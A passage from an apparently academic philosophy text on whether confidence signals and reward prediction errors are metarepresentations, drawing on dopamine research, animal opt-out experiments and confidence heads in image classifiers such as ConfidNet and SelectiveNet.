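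The theory also limits how far content can exceed a creature's abilities. A frog that never learns to stop snapping at pellets does not represent flies in this sense, but an animal that would learn to tell pellets from flies may.

This approach gives an attractive result for the two heads with equal loss. Further training with better evidence and correctness labels would push both heads towards tracking correct answers, so both outputs would be about correctness, although one head currently reads the margin and the other familiarity. The random twin's output would also be about correctness as soon as someone attached the same training process, because the twin would then have the same future as the trained head.

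Buckner would resist part of this application. He sets aside learning from labels because a programmer or "oracle" supplies the right answers, and a theory of content should explain what makes them right. He relies on systems that detect their own errors by comparing predictions with what happens next, and he is concerned with whole animals, not their parts. Most confidence heads learn from outside labels, and a frozen head does not learn at all. A head that can never correct itself resembles the frog, so on this approach its output would represent at most something modest, such as a large margin.

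A future that depends on engineers is also an unreliable basis for content. If engineers intend to retrain the head next month on familiarity labels, its output would seem to be about familiarity today, even while a gate uses it to release right answers. Shea makes two related objections to theories that define functions by future benefits, such as an expected contribution to reproduction. First, almost any effect would be beneficial in some circumstances, so there would be too many functions. Second, a future benefit cannot explain why a system behaves as it does now.

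Buckner can partly answer the first objection, because his theory relies only on the most likely course of learning in the system's actual environment. He can reply to the second that content serves a different purpose, which includes predicting how an animal will revise its behaviour after a mistake. That is useful when the animal is still learning, but it doesn't help explain why the gate earned 350 points last month.

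The theory may also depend partly on history. It refers to error-correcting learning that is functioning properly, since a broken learning mechanism could change a representation in any direction. If proper functioning depends on what the mechanism was selected or designed to do, then a twin whose learning mechanism also arose by chance has no standard of proper functioning, and its signals have no content until it acquires one.

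## Reward prediction errors in the brain

Gradient descent changes a confidence head's weights according to the gap between the head's output and the label. The training program calculates this gap, and the finished head does not use it. Some brains seem to broadcast a similar gap as a signal. Certain dopamine neurons in the midbrain briefly fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Shea (2012), in *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational*, argued that this signal is a metarepresentation because whether it is correct depends on what another brain state represents. This is the best-developed argument that a single number involved in learning can be about another representation. If High means "the answer is correct", it seems to be about another representation too.

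### How the error drives learning

Suppose a rat expects an average of 0.6 units of juice from pressing a lever, and one press delivers 1 unit. The reward prediction error is the reward minus the expectation, or 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The rat then adds a fraction of the error to its expectation. If that fraction, called the learning rate, is 0.1, the new expectation is 0.6 + (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.64.

Psychologists call this rule the Rescorla–Wagner model. Starkweather and Uchida explain that the expectation starts at zero, so the first rewards change it a lot and later ones change it less. If every press delivered 1 unit of reward, the expectation would rise from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271.

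The rule also works when rewards are irregular. Suppose the lever delivers 1 unit on 80 per cent of presses and nothing on the rest. When the expectation is 0.6, a rewarded press raises it by 0.04 and an unrewarded one lowers it by 0.06, so it rises by 0.02 on average. At 0.8, the lever's true average, the rises and falls balance, so the expectation settles close to that value.

Temporal difference learning, a method from computer science, applies the same idea from moment to moment. Leaving out any discount for delay, the error is

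δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, and the two V terms are the further rewards expected after and before the latest event. The error can therefore be large before any reward arrives, if an event changes how much reward the animal expects.

Common Currencies' *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post about Shea's paper, describes the best-known evidence that dopamine neurons signal this error. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published recordings in 1997 from monkeys that had learned to expect juice about a second after a cue, such as a light or a sound. If we call the juice 1 unit and assume that the monkeys had fully learned to expect it, the formula matches what the neurons did:

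| Event | Reward | Expected before | Expected after | Error | Dopamine neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cue appears | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | fire more |
| Juice follows the cue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no change |
| Juice arrives without a cue | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | fire more |
| No juice follows the cue | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | fire less |

These results count against the once-popular idea that dopamine signals pleasure. The neurons responded to a cue that was not rewarding in itself, and did not respond to juice that the monkey expected.

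Some researchers now favour a different theory of dopamine, ANCCR. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* defends the older theory with a 2020 experiment in which researchers used virtual reality to move mice suddenly closer to or farther from a reward. Dopamine signals briefly rose after the forward jumps and fell after the backward ones, as the change from V(now) to V(next) predicts. There is also evidence that dopamine carries errors about features of a reward other than its value, which would make the signal's content richer, but it would still be about predictions. If dopamine turned out to do something else, Shea would lose his best example, but his argument would still apply to any signal that played this part in learning.

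### Shea's test

Shea counts a signal as a metarepresentation if its correctness condition, or its satisfaction condition if it is a directive, involves the content of another representation. Representing only the form of another representation isn't enough. Common Currencies gives the example of a price tag. The remark that the price is more than the speaker planned to spend is a metarepresentation because it is about the tag's content, whereas the remark that a dot-matrix printer produced the tag is only about its form. A system can have metarepresentations without having a concept of representation.

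Shea applies the test to a simple model of choice. As Pain and Mann describe it, the system chooses actions in proportion to the payoffs it expects from them, then uses the prediction error after each payoff to update its expectation for that action. The expectation is a first-order representation because it represents how much reward the action brings on average. The error has both descriptive content, that this expectation differs from the latest payoff by a certain amount, and directive content, to revise the expectation up or down in proportion. It is therefore one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations.

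In the lever example, an error signal of 0.4 is correct because the rat expected 0.6 and received 1. If the rat had expected 0.9, the same signal would have been false, and the correct signal would have been 0.1. A change in what the rat's expectation represents can therefore make the signal false even if the lever and the juice stay the same. The false signal would also do harm by raising the expectation to 0.94 instead of 0.91.

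### Could the error be about the world alone?

Shea considers deflationary readings, which try to explain a signal's role without taking it to be about other representations. The simplest such reading, that the error represents the size of the reward, faces the problem that the same error can follow different rewards. An error of 0.4 could follow a reward of 1 if the rat expected 0.6, or a reward of 0.5 if it expected 0.1.

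The error signal works because it compares the reward with what the rat expects, even when that expectation is wrong. This counts against a more plausible proposal, that the error represents how far the reward exceeded the lever's actual average, which involves only the juice and the lever. That average is 0.8, so a correct signal would then be 0.2 after a rewarded press and −0.8 after an unrewarded one. Since four presses in five are rewarded, these signals would cancel out over time. They would not move the rat's expectation from 0.6 towards 0.8 overall, so the rat would not learn what the lever is worth.

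On a purely directive reading, a directive about the expectation fits better than one about the lever, such as "press this lever more often". The same error changes the expectation by the same amount each time. In the model, a positive error also makes a press more likely, but by an amount that depends on the alternatives. Raising the expectation from 0.6 to 0.64 raises the chance of a press from 40 to about 41.6 per cent if the rat expects 0.9 from a second lever, but only from about 85.7 to 86.5 per cent if it expects 0.1.

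The error might also be about the expectation's vehicle, as the remark about the printer is about the form of the price tag. Suppose one group of neurons fires 10 times a second for each unit of reward expected, and another fires 20 times a second for each unit received. If the rat expects and gets 0.6 units, the groups fire 6 and 12 times a second. A signal that measured the difference between these rates would raise an expectation that was already right.

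We could repair this reading by doubling the first rate before comparing it with the second. That would work in this brain, but it wouldn't explain why the rat learns unless we add that the adjusted rates now stand for equal amounts of reward. The error is therefore about the relation between expected and received reward, by the standard of unmediated explanation that Shea later developed. Egan could reply that the firing rates and the juice explain everything and that content is a gloss. But her reply applies equally to the rat's expectation, so it gives no special reason to deny that the error is about another representation.

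### Evaluations instead of representations

Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, accepts that prediction errors are about something but denies that they are representations. She regards them as internal evaluations that a system makes under constraints from the outside world and uses to adjust to circumstances. She argues that evaluations have their own purpose, conditions of operation and kind of standard.

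Figdor starts from an objection that Godfrey-Smith raised to Skyrms, who measures a signal's information by how much it changes probabilities. Godfrey-Smith argued that a receiver needs to know how the world probably is, and gains nothing more from knowing how far the probabilities have moved. The gate in the worked system seems to support his objection. Its decision depends on whether the chance of a correct answer is above 0.8, which can't be worked out from the fact that High raises the chance by 15 percentage points.

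But a receiver that already has the old value may need only the change. The rat's brain stores the expectation of 0.6, so an error of 0.4 is enough to update it. Figdor connects this with Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a sender can use less capacity by leaving out redundant information.

This is a good explanation of why a brain would send errors, but it does not show that errors are not representations. When the signal is 0.4 and the real difference is 0.1, the rat revises its expectation by too much, and repeated mistakes of this kind would lead to bad choices. Figdor can call this a faulty evaluation. But if it is faulty because it does not match the difference between the expected and actual reward, it has a correctness condition that involves the expectation's content, which is all Shea's test requires. The signal is like an evaluation in that it assesses a prediction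 instead of adding to the rat's picture of its surroundings, but it could still be a metarepresentation.

### Errors in a hierarchy of predictions

Pain and Mann extend Shea's argument to predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input using a hierarchy of models. On this theory, each model sends predictions to the one below and receives an error signal when they are wrong. It then adjusts to account for the error and passes any remaining error to the model above.

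Applying Millikan's theory, Pain and Mann treat the lower model as the producer of the error signal and the higher model as its consumer. The higher model succeeds by making better predictions, and the error helps it to do so if it correctly indicates how far the last prediction was from the input. The error therefore describes the size of that discrepancy. It also directs the higher model to revise itself, or to bring about an action that makes the prediction true. Because the descriptive content concerns what the prediction represented, Pain and Mann conclude that the error is a metarepresentation. (They do not regard it as settled that brains contain such hierarchies.)

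Shea's model stores only one expected reward for each action, and the error is about that number. In a predictive hierarchy, the error is about the prediction, not the whole model that produced it. The distinction matters because a model of the world may contain many assumptions, and one failed prediction does not show which is wrong.

Pain and Mann depart from this account in one example, where someone wakes at night and mistakes a pile of clothes on a chair for a sinister figure. They give both the predictions and the prediction errors the content "there is a sinister figure". But an error signal about how far a prediction missed should have a different content from the prediction, so their general account is more convincing than this example.

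Pain and Mann also consider the worry that this order of explanation is backwards, because a metarepresentation should depend on the representation it is about, but here the first-order representation seems to depend on error signals. They answer that how a representation gets its content differs from how it stays accurate. In their view, a model gets its content by resembling the causal structure of the world, and may start with some inborn structure that resembles it only loosely. Error signals then make the model more accurate.

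Shea can give a similar answer for the rat. Its expectation represents the lever's average reward because the rat chooses well when the two match, and we can explain this without mentioning how the rat corrects the expectation. Buckner has a harder time answering because he grounds content in a creature's ability to detect its own misrepresentations through prediction errors. If those errors were metarepresentations, their content would presuppose the first-order content they are supposed to help establish. Buckner would therefore do better to describe the errors without appealing to content, as an engineer can when describing how a network is trained.

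### Applying the test to High

Several readings of High and Low fail Shea's test for metarepresentation. "The input is unfamiliar" fails because it is about a photograph and the training set, and "the margin is large" fails because it is only about the size of two scores.

"The answer just computed is true" seems to pass. Suppose the photograph shows a cat and the head outputs High. On this reading, High is true if the classifier answered "cat" and false if it answered "dog". The photograph is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what the answer represents.

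The rival is a first-order content such as "this is a case where choosing A is rewarded". In some systems, the two contents can't be distinguished. For example, if a classifier can only answer "cat" or abstain, its answer is correct whenever there is a cat in the photograph. "The answer is correct" and "there is a cat" would then be true in the same cases, and the gate would earn the same points either way. The first-order reading is simpler, so we would need a further reason to prefer the other.

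With many classes, the correct answers have no single fact about the photographs in common. They share only that the photograph shows whatever the answer names. That condition involves the answer's content, so it passes the test. Someone could still argue that High has a different first-order content each time, meaning that there is a cat after the answer "cat" and that there is a lorry after the answer "lorry". High would then be true in exactly the same cases, so we can't rule out this reading from the gate's score. The argument for metarepresentation is therefore weaker for High than for the dopamine signal. The rat would fail to learn if its error signal were true on the first-order reading, whereas the gate would score just as well if High were.

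The gate treats every answer in the same way, which favours the metarepresentational reading. It releases or withholds an answer according to its score, without using the answer's content. A different consumer might use both the score and the content. Suppose researchers estimate how many of their photographs show foxes by adding up the scores of all the "fox" answers, so that ten such answers with scores of 0.9 count as nine foxes. For this purpose, 0.9 is the probability that a photograph shows a fox. On a consumer-based theory, the same output could then be a metarepresentation for the gate and part of a first-order representation for the researchers' count. Correlation could not distinguish these uses, as Sebastián and Artiga argued more generally.

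In a related dispute about human feelings of uncertainty, Peter Carruthers and others argue that probability estimates are enough to produce these feelings, without any assessment of one's own thinking. Spatan (2024), in *Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty*, replies that people's feelings can vary when their probability estimates do not, and that the account leaves out the connection between these feelings and knowledge. Someone may think it 99.9 per cent likely that their lottery ticket will lose, for example, without feeling that they know it will. Spatan's argument is about people who can reflect on themselves, so it gives little help with a classifier, but it suggests that a number that works as a probability may lack some of what people mean by confidence.

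### Confidence without repetition

Even if High is about the answer "cat", it need not repeat the content "cat". Shea and Frith make this point about confidence in general in *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition* (2019). They define confidence as a representation of the probability that another representation is correct or, more broadly, of how reliable or appropriate it is. A visual experience might represent that an object is moving left and also represent itself as likely to be correct, and the second content need not repeat the first.

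One can understand the sentence "What the witness said is true" without knowing what the witness said, even though its truth depends on it. The confidence signal High is similar, since it means the same whether the answer is "cat" or "lorry". The dopamine signal doesn't repeat the expectation either, because the same error can follow many different expectations. The timing and wiring of the system connect each signal with a particular representation.

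Shea and Frith do not count every internal probability as confidence. Groups of neurons in the visual system may represent how probable it is that an object is moving in each direction. Such a code might give leftward motion a probability of 0.7, but that probability is about the object, so the code is not metacognitive. If the system then settles on "left" and assigns a probability of 0.7 to that verdict being right, the second 0.7 is confidence, because it is about one of the system's own representations.

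Whether a quantity is metacognitive can also depend on how a system uses it. The precision of a signal is the inverse of its variance, and low precision may come from variation in the world or from noise in the system's own processing. Suppose the visual estimate of an object's width is 10 centimetres, with a variance of 1, and the estimate from touch is 12 centimetres, with a variance of 4. Weighting by precision gives the visual estimate four times the weight of the other, so the combined estimate is (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 12) = 10.4 centimetres. Shea and Frith argue that a brain that combines signals in this way treats low precision as a sign of noise in the source, and that this use makes precision metacognitive. This fits the consumer-based approach, on which the same variance could be about the world for one mechanism and about a sense's reliability for another.

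### Higher-order theories of consciousness

Higher-order thought theories of consciousness require more than Shea's test does. They hold that a conscious experience with a certain content depends on a further representation that one is in a state with that content, so the further representation must repeat the content. Shea and Frith contrast saying that John is uncertain with saying that he is sure Tehran is Iran's capital. Both describe John's state of mind, but only the second includes what he believes.

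High and the dopamine signal are more like the first remark, so even if both are metarepresentations, neither is the kind these theories require. High could not explain why an experience was of a cat rather than a lorry, because it would be the same in both cases.

A higher-order theorist could drop the requirement to repeat the content and ask only for some metarepresentation, but the theory would then be much easier to satisfy. If Shea is right about reward learning, every expectation that an error signal corrects would count as conscious, and if High is about the answer, so would the example classifier's answers. Few people would accept either result, so the theory would need a further condition to exclude these cases.

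Shea and Frith's own proposal combines confidence with a global workspace, a system that makes information available for reasoning, planning and speech. They argue that representations in the workspace always come with confidence or some similar measure, because the workspace brings together information from very different sources. For example, someone deciding whether to shake hands may have to combine a sense of how easy the other person's hand is to reach with a guess about whether that person expects a handshake. Knowing how reliable each one is makes it possible to weigh them against each other.

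This argument shows that confidence would be useful in the workspace, but it does not show that the workspace needs it. Shea and Frith acknowledge that a system could reason without tracking reliability, though they expect it to reason less well. They also accept that some metacognition is unconscious, so an unconscious confidence signal is consistent with their hypothesis. A representation that was available for reasoning and speech but had no measure of reliability attached would be a counterexample.

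## Confidence in animals that may decline a test

In some animal experiments, researchers know both what a confidence signal does and what rewards result from it. The animal can decline a test and take a small, certain reward instead, or it can show its confidence by how long it waits for a reward. The experimenters set the payoffs, as the engineers did for the gate, and sometimes record or silence the neurons that seem to carry the signal.

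### Declining a memory test

Robert Hampton published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2001. A rhesus monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from others. On some trials it could decline the test. According to Times Higher Education, the monkey got a favourite food for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and a lesser reward for declining.

*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that the monkeys made more mistakes and declined more tests after longer delays. When they had a choice, they stayed accurate even on the long-delay tests they accepted. Learning to decline after any long delay could explain why they declined more tests, but not why they stayed accurate on those they accepted. Monkeys using only the delay would treat all tests with the same delay alike, so they could not pick out the ones they would get right. They must have used something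 else that varied from trial to trial, most likely the state of their memory.

Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, used a harder test. Six monkeys each saw five pictures in a row, then two of the five together, and had to touch the one that had come first. A right answer earned two food pellets, and a wrong one earned none and led to a time-out. On two-thirds of the trials, the monkey could decline the test and receive one pellet. The monkeys made the most mistakes when the two pictures had been close together in the list, and they declined those tests most often. They were also more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they could not decline.

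Learned rewards for particular pictures cannot explain this, because the computer drew the pictures at random from a set of 6,000. Each one came up about once in 1,200 trials and could be the right answer one time and the wrong answer the next. The monkeys also did not simply decline when they noticed themselves hesitating. They took about 0.2 seconds longer to decline than to accept, but how often they declined varied with the spacing of the pictures, while their response times did not.

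The experiment does not separate correctness from difficulty as well. A monkey that declined every closely spaced pair, whether or not it remembered the order, would also have been more accurate on the tests it accepted. But it would have had to use memory to tell which pairs were close, because nothing on the screen showed this.

### A sure reward for monkeys

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, recorded neurons while two monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The monkeys saw the dots for 0.1 to 0.9 seconds and later reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. On half the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots disappeared. Looking at it earned a sure reward, about 80 per cent as large as the reward for a right answer. The monkeys could not predict when it would appear,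 so they had to judge the direction every time.

The monkeys took the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. At almost every level of difficulty, they were more accurate when they turned it down than on trials that did not offer it. The same pattern appeared when the experimenters repeated identical displays, so the monkeys were not simply responding to how hard the display was.

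The 70 recorded neurons were in a part of parietal cortex where activity builds up as evidence accumulates for one direction. High activity preceded a choice of that direction, and low activity a choice of the other. Intermediate activity made the monkey more likely to take the sure reward, even though the neurons reached that level before the third target appeared. Even when the displays were identical, random fluctuations in firing helped predict the monkey's choice, so the signal tracked the monkey's state on each occasion, not only the difficulty of the display. But the experiment did not alter the neurons' activity, so it does not prove that the monkeys used this signal.

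Kiani and Shadlen explain the results with a simple model. Evidence for left or right adds up until it reaches a limit or the display ends, and the odds of being right depend on both the amount of evidence and the time taken. The monkey takes the sure reward if those odds are too low. They argue that a monkey could learn this by associating the neural activity with reward, so a metacognitive explanation isn't needed.

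### How long a rat will wait

Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, trained rats to judge which of two odours was stronger in a mixture. The reward came after a delay, during which a rat could give up and start a new trial. The rats tended to give up on uncertain trials. The philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, reports that about 20 per cent of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, predicted whether the rat had chosen correctly.

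Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, turned this into a graded measure. Ten rats chose the left or right port according to which odour was stronger. Water usually arrived 0.5 to 8 seconds after a correct choice. After an incorrect choice nothing happened, and the rat had to decide when to leave. To see how long rats would wait after correct choices, the experimenters withheld the water on 10 to 15 per cent of those trials.

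A rat that wants as much water as possible should leave when the expected rate of reward from staying falls below what it could earn elsewhere. Lak and colleagues show that the best waiting time is

T = τ ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − kτ)/(kτ) ]

Here C is the rat's confidence that its choice was right, τ is the time constant of the delays (1.5 seconds), and k is the average rate of reward it gives up by staying. If k is one drop every 15 seconds, the rat should wait about 6.6 seconds when C is 0.9 and 3.9 seconds when C is 0.6.

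In their model, C depends on how far the rat's noisy reading of the mixture lies from the 50 per cent boundary between left and right. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a reading of 60 per cent gives a C of 0.84, and a reading of 70 per cent gives 0.98. This distance resembles the margin in the worked system.

The model correctly predicts that as mixtures get easier, rats wait longer after right choices and less time after wrong ones. A rat gets an easy mixture wrong only when its reading crosses the boundary, and the reading usually ends up just on the wrong side, so confidence after such mistakes is low. The rats waited for different times after right and wrong choices about the same mixture, so their waiting did not depend only on difficulty.

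Lak and colleagues then used a drug to silence orbitofrontal cortex in four of the rats. These rats chose as accurately as before and waited about as long on average, but they left sooner after correct choices and stayed longer after wrong ones. In three other rats, the drug landed to one side of the region and had no such effect.

This is better evidence about use than a change in how often an animal declines. In an earlier experiment, silencing part of the thalamus made monkeys decline more often without harming their judgements. Lak and colleagues point out that those monkeys may just have become more cautious or less attentive. More caution alone would not make rats wait longer after mistakes and leave sooner after correct choices.

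The result does not show that orbitofrontal cortex produces the confidence signal, and Lak and colleagues think other regions probably compute it and pass it to orbitofrontal cortex. Orbitofrontal cortex may be more like the gate than the head, turning expectations into decisions about when to act. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity* offers some support for this. When researchers silenced the region in eight mice, the peaks of the animals' response times no longer shifted with the probability of a beep.

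### Learned rewards and new stimuli

Some psychologists think that ordinary reward learning can explain these results. An animal may learn that guessing about an intermediate stimulus is seldom rewarded, and so learn to decline the test when that stimulus appears. Proust replies that the rats' confidence differed between right and wrong choices about the same odour mixture. A reward associated with the mixture could not explain that difference.

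This reply does not rule out the possibility that the rat associates rewards with its own reading of the mixture. Suppose a mixture with 56 per cent of one odour produces a reading of 48 per cent. The rat goes to the wrong port, but soon leaves because choices based on readings near 50 per cent have been rewarded only about half the time. It could learn this without representing its choice as right or wrong. Kiani and Shadlen's explanation has the same form.

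Testing animals on new stimuli helps rule out such associations. If a monkey has learned what particular stimuli or readings are worth, it should have to learn again when the task changes. If it declines the right tests from the start of the new task, it must be using something that the old and new tests have in common. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that rhesus monkeys have passed tests of this kind. They declined more matching tests after long intervals, and also when the experimenters had shown them no picture to remember.

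A monkey could still pass by declining whenever it hesitated, because hesitation can accompany any difficult test. Hampton's criteria for animal metacognition therefore also exclude explanations based on visible behaviour, cues in the surroundings and competition between responses. Templer and colleagues guarded against competition by making the test pictures unresponsive until the monkey accepted the test, so a strong urge to touch a picture could not pre-empt the choice to decline.

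A neuron that tracks confidence about odours might likewise be specific to smell. In *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Masset, Ott and colleagues argue that a signal that supports metacognition should arise regardless of the source of the information and should guide more than one kind of behaviour. They report that single neurons in orbitofrontal cortex meet this standard, which makes it less likely that the neurons merely signal the value of one odour, or of one interpretation of it.

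### What the parties disagree about

Hampton (2019) concludes that some monkey metacognition seems to rest on introspection of private mental states. Templer and colleagues call memory monitoring private because only a memory's owner has direct access to its condition. But privacy alone does not make a signal about the animal's own mind. The margin in the worked system is also hidden from anyone who sees only the answers.

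Proust distinguishes two kinds of metacognition. Conceptual metacognition uses concepts such as knowledge and belief, as when someone thinks "I solved this problem". Procedural metacognition monitors and controls a cognitive process without those concepts. It relies on cues such as how quickly an answer comes to mind, or how many alternatives come with it, and these produce a feeling of confidence or doubt. In Proust's view, such a feeling evaluates the process but is not a metarepresentation, because it does not refer to the content of any thought.

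Studies of children support the claim that monitoring does not require concepts of mind. Three-year-olds can skip questions they are likely to get wrong, and Proust cites a study in which this ability was unrelated to how well they did on tests of whether they understood false beliefs. In another experiment, infants aged 12 and 18 months pointed to the box where they thought a toy was hidden, then searched longer when they had pointed correctly, much as the rats waited longer after correct choices.

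Josef Perner, a developmental psychologist, takes a more demanding view of metacognition. According to Proust, he uses the word to mean reflecting on one's own mental processes, which requires concepts of mental states. By that standard, an animal does not show metacognition just by declining the tests it would probably fail. Proust objects that this settles the issue by definition. The objection is fair if the question is whether animals monitor their own thinking, but it does not show that animals reflect on their thinking.

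The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that feelings of uncertainty are first-order states, meaning they concern the world and what to do in it. In a 2012 paper with J. Brendan Ritchie, he suggested that an uncertain animal may feel bad about the chance of missing a reward rather than the chance of being wrong. He later compared such feelings to curiosity, which he treats as an attitude towards a question. An animal can want to find out where the food is without having a concept of knowledge.

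Carruthers also worries that Proust's definition is too broad. If predicting and correcting one's own processing is enough for metacognition, the systems that control movement seem to qualify. Proust answers that metacognition controls cognitive activities such as remembering, and does so through conscious feelings that an agent can choose whether to follow. This answer is less convincing for rats. Shea notes in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* that it is not firmly established, particularly for animals, that procedural metacognition works through feelings.

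Shea's own example is the feeling that one thought follows from another. Given "if the card is green, it is red underneath", most people find it easier to reason from "it is green" than from "it is not red underneath". Shea proposes that the easier inference comes with a stronger feeling of reliability. The feeling makes a person more willing to rely on the conclusion and less likely to stop and check, and experience gradually adjusts the feeling. He concludes that it represents something like "this transition is reliable", meaning that the conclusion is likely to be true if the premises are.

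The feeling has no parts that stand for "transition" or "reliable", and a person can have it without having those concepts. Shea still counts it as a metarepresentation, because its correctness depends on how well a process deals with contents. He cites Carruthers's more recent work as also accepting that metarepresentations need not be conceptual, so the first-order reading may no longer be Carruthers's whole view.

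### What made declining pay

On a consumer-based theory, the content depends on what had to be true for the animal's response to pay while it was learning. Ignoring time-outs, these were the consequences of the cautious response, compared with giving an answer or continuing to wait:

| Experiment | Cautious response | If the answer was wrong | If the answer was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Templer and colleagues | Decline the test | Gains 1 pellet | Loses 1 pellet |
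| Kiani and Shadlen | Take the sure reward | Gains 0.8 of a full reward | Loses 0.2 of a full reward |
| Lak and colleagues | Leave the port | Saves time | Usually loses the water |

In the memory and motion tests, the monkey did better by declining when its answer would have been wrong. Long delays, close spacing and weak motion mattered only because they made wrong answers more likely. This favours the view that the confidence signal is about the answer.

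The signal probably means that the chance of being right is too low, not simply that the answer is wrong. With only two options, a monkey that knew its first answer was wrong could earn the full reward by choosing the other. In the motion task, the sure reward was worth taking if the chance of being right was below about 0.8, the same figure as for the gate. In the order test, a guess was right half the time, so it earned one pellet on average, the same as declining. Only the time-out made declining better, so that experiment is weaker evidence about content than about monitoring. The rats' waiting times are the clearest evidence for graded content, because the best time to leave changes with confidence across its whole range.

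None of this requires the animal to have a concept of memory or belief, so the consumer-based account supports the view of Proust, Shea and Perner that declining a test does not show reflection. It gives less support to Proust's claim that metarepresentation is not involved. Proust stresses that the cues behind confidence are features of processing, such as speed, but a signal need not be about what produces it.

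In an experiment that Beran and Friedlein describe in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*, monkeys bet more on their memory of pictures that were easy to see, although such pictures were no easier to remember. If the monkeys' confidence signal represented ease of processing, it was accurate, and whatever used it to bet made the mistake. If it got its content from its use in earlier betting, it represented their chances of being right and overstated them. The second reading better explains why the bets did badly.

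Carruthers's first-order reading is strongest for the waiting rats. Waiting benefits the rat if water is coming, which is a fact about the port, just as the hen's call is about food on the ground. A right choice helps only because the experimenters reward it, and when they withheld water after a right choice, waiting was useless. By Shea's standard of unmediated explanation, the signal that directly controls waiting may therefore represent that water is coming. An earlier signal could still represent that the choice was right, because this would help explain how the rat comes to expect water.

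A first-order reading of the monkeys' signals is harder to give. One candidate, "accepting the test will earn two pellets", restates the success that the content is supposed to explain, and no pellets are on their way before the monkey answers. Another, "this picture came first", is about the world, but the monkey used its confidence in the same way whichever picture it favoured. As with the gate, this is evidence, but not proof, that the signal is about the answer.

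Evidence that animals weigh confidence against changing stakes also suggests that confidence is not the same as expected reward. Proust describes monkeys that collected tokens by classifying images and lost them all after a mistake. Before each answer they could cash in their tokens, but then had to take a time-out. They cashed in mostly when they were uncertain, and Proust argues that they combined their uncertainty with the risk of losing what they had saved. If so, they needed a signal about their chance of being right that was separate from what the answer was worth, much like the gate that receives a different penalty for each job.

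The payoffs also bear on Shea's suggestion that epistemic feelings are about reliability. The reward on a single test depends on whether the animal's answer is correct, and even a reliable memory is sometimes wrong. But reliability becomes a better candidate for what the signal represents if the signal also affects whether the animal keeps trusting that kind of memory.

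## Confidence heads and novelty scores in image classifiers

Experimenters choose an animal's rewards during testing, but evolution and earlier experience have also shaped its confidence signals. Engineers who train an image classifier can write an exact formula for what the training rewards, so researchers can compare signals that serve the same purpose but have different training histories.

The simplest signal is the classifier's highest class probability, which needs no extra training. A function called softmax produces the probabilities by converting the classifier's scores for the different classes into numbers that add up to 1. With only two classes, the signal depends only on the margin. Training usually minimises −log p, where p is the probability given to the true class. This loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each class is correct, which gives some reason to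 think the softmax score is about correctness. In practice the score is often too high. In *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), it averaged 0.981 on 1,000 images held back from training, but only 92.4 per cent of the answers were right.

### What each objective rewards

ConfidNet is the confidence head that learns to predict the probability a classifier gives to the true class. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, built it by adding five layers to a frozen classifier. If c* is the target and ĉ is the head's output, training minimises the average squared gap over N images:

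L = (1/N) Σ (ĉ − c*)²

The confidence head is trained to predict the probability that the classifier gives the true class, because that probability is usually low when the answer is wrong, whereas the top softmax score is often still high.

The objective favours correctness as the content of the score, but only approximately. Squared error trains the head to predict the average probability that the classifier gives the true class, which is not the same as the chance that its answer is right. Suppose the classifier is right 60 per cent of the time in each of two groups of images. In the first group it gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9, and when it is wrong it gives the true class 0.05. The best score for this group is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.56. In the second group the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.4, and the best score is 0.49. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would release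 the answers for the first group and withhold those for the second, although both sets are equally likely to be right.

Corbière and colleagues also describe a target closer to correctness, the probability of the true class divided by the probability of the chosen class. This ratio is 1 for every right answer and less than 1 for every wrong one, but they warn that it may be harder to learn.

*SelectiveNet* trains the gate and the classifier together. One part of the network gives an answer, and another gives a number g between 0 and 1 that determines whether to accept it. The engineers first choose the coverage c, the share of images that the system should answer. Training then minimises

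L = (Σ ℓg / Σ g) + λ max(0, c − φ)²

Here ℓ is the loss on each answer, φ is the average value of g, and λ controls the penalty for answering too few images. The first term is the average loss on accepted answers, with each answer counted in proportion to its g. (A further output has to answer every image during training, so that the network does not neglect the difficult ones before it has learned useful features.)

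The gate is trained without labels for whether an answer is right. If R is the current value of the first term, the slope of that term with respect to one image's g is (ℓ − R)/Σg. Training therefore raises g for answers whose loss is below the average for accepted answers and lowers it for the rest, while the penalty pushes every g up if coverage is too low. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right could pass when the target is 95 per cent coverage and fail when it is 70 per cent. This favours a comparative content, such as "this answer is among the safest 70 per cent". The training also supports the directive content "answer", since g already controls how much each answer counts.

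Training for a particular coverage improved the results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the system classified 70 per cent of the images and abstained on the rest, its error rate was 0.32 per cent, compared with 0.42 per cent for an ordinary classifier with a threshold on the softmax score. With no abstention, the error rate was 6.79 per cent.

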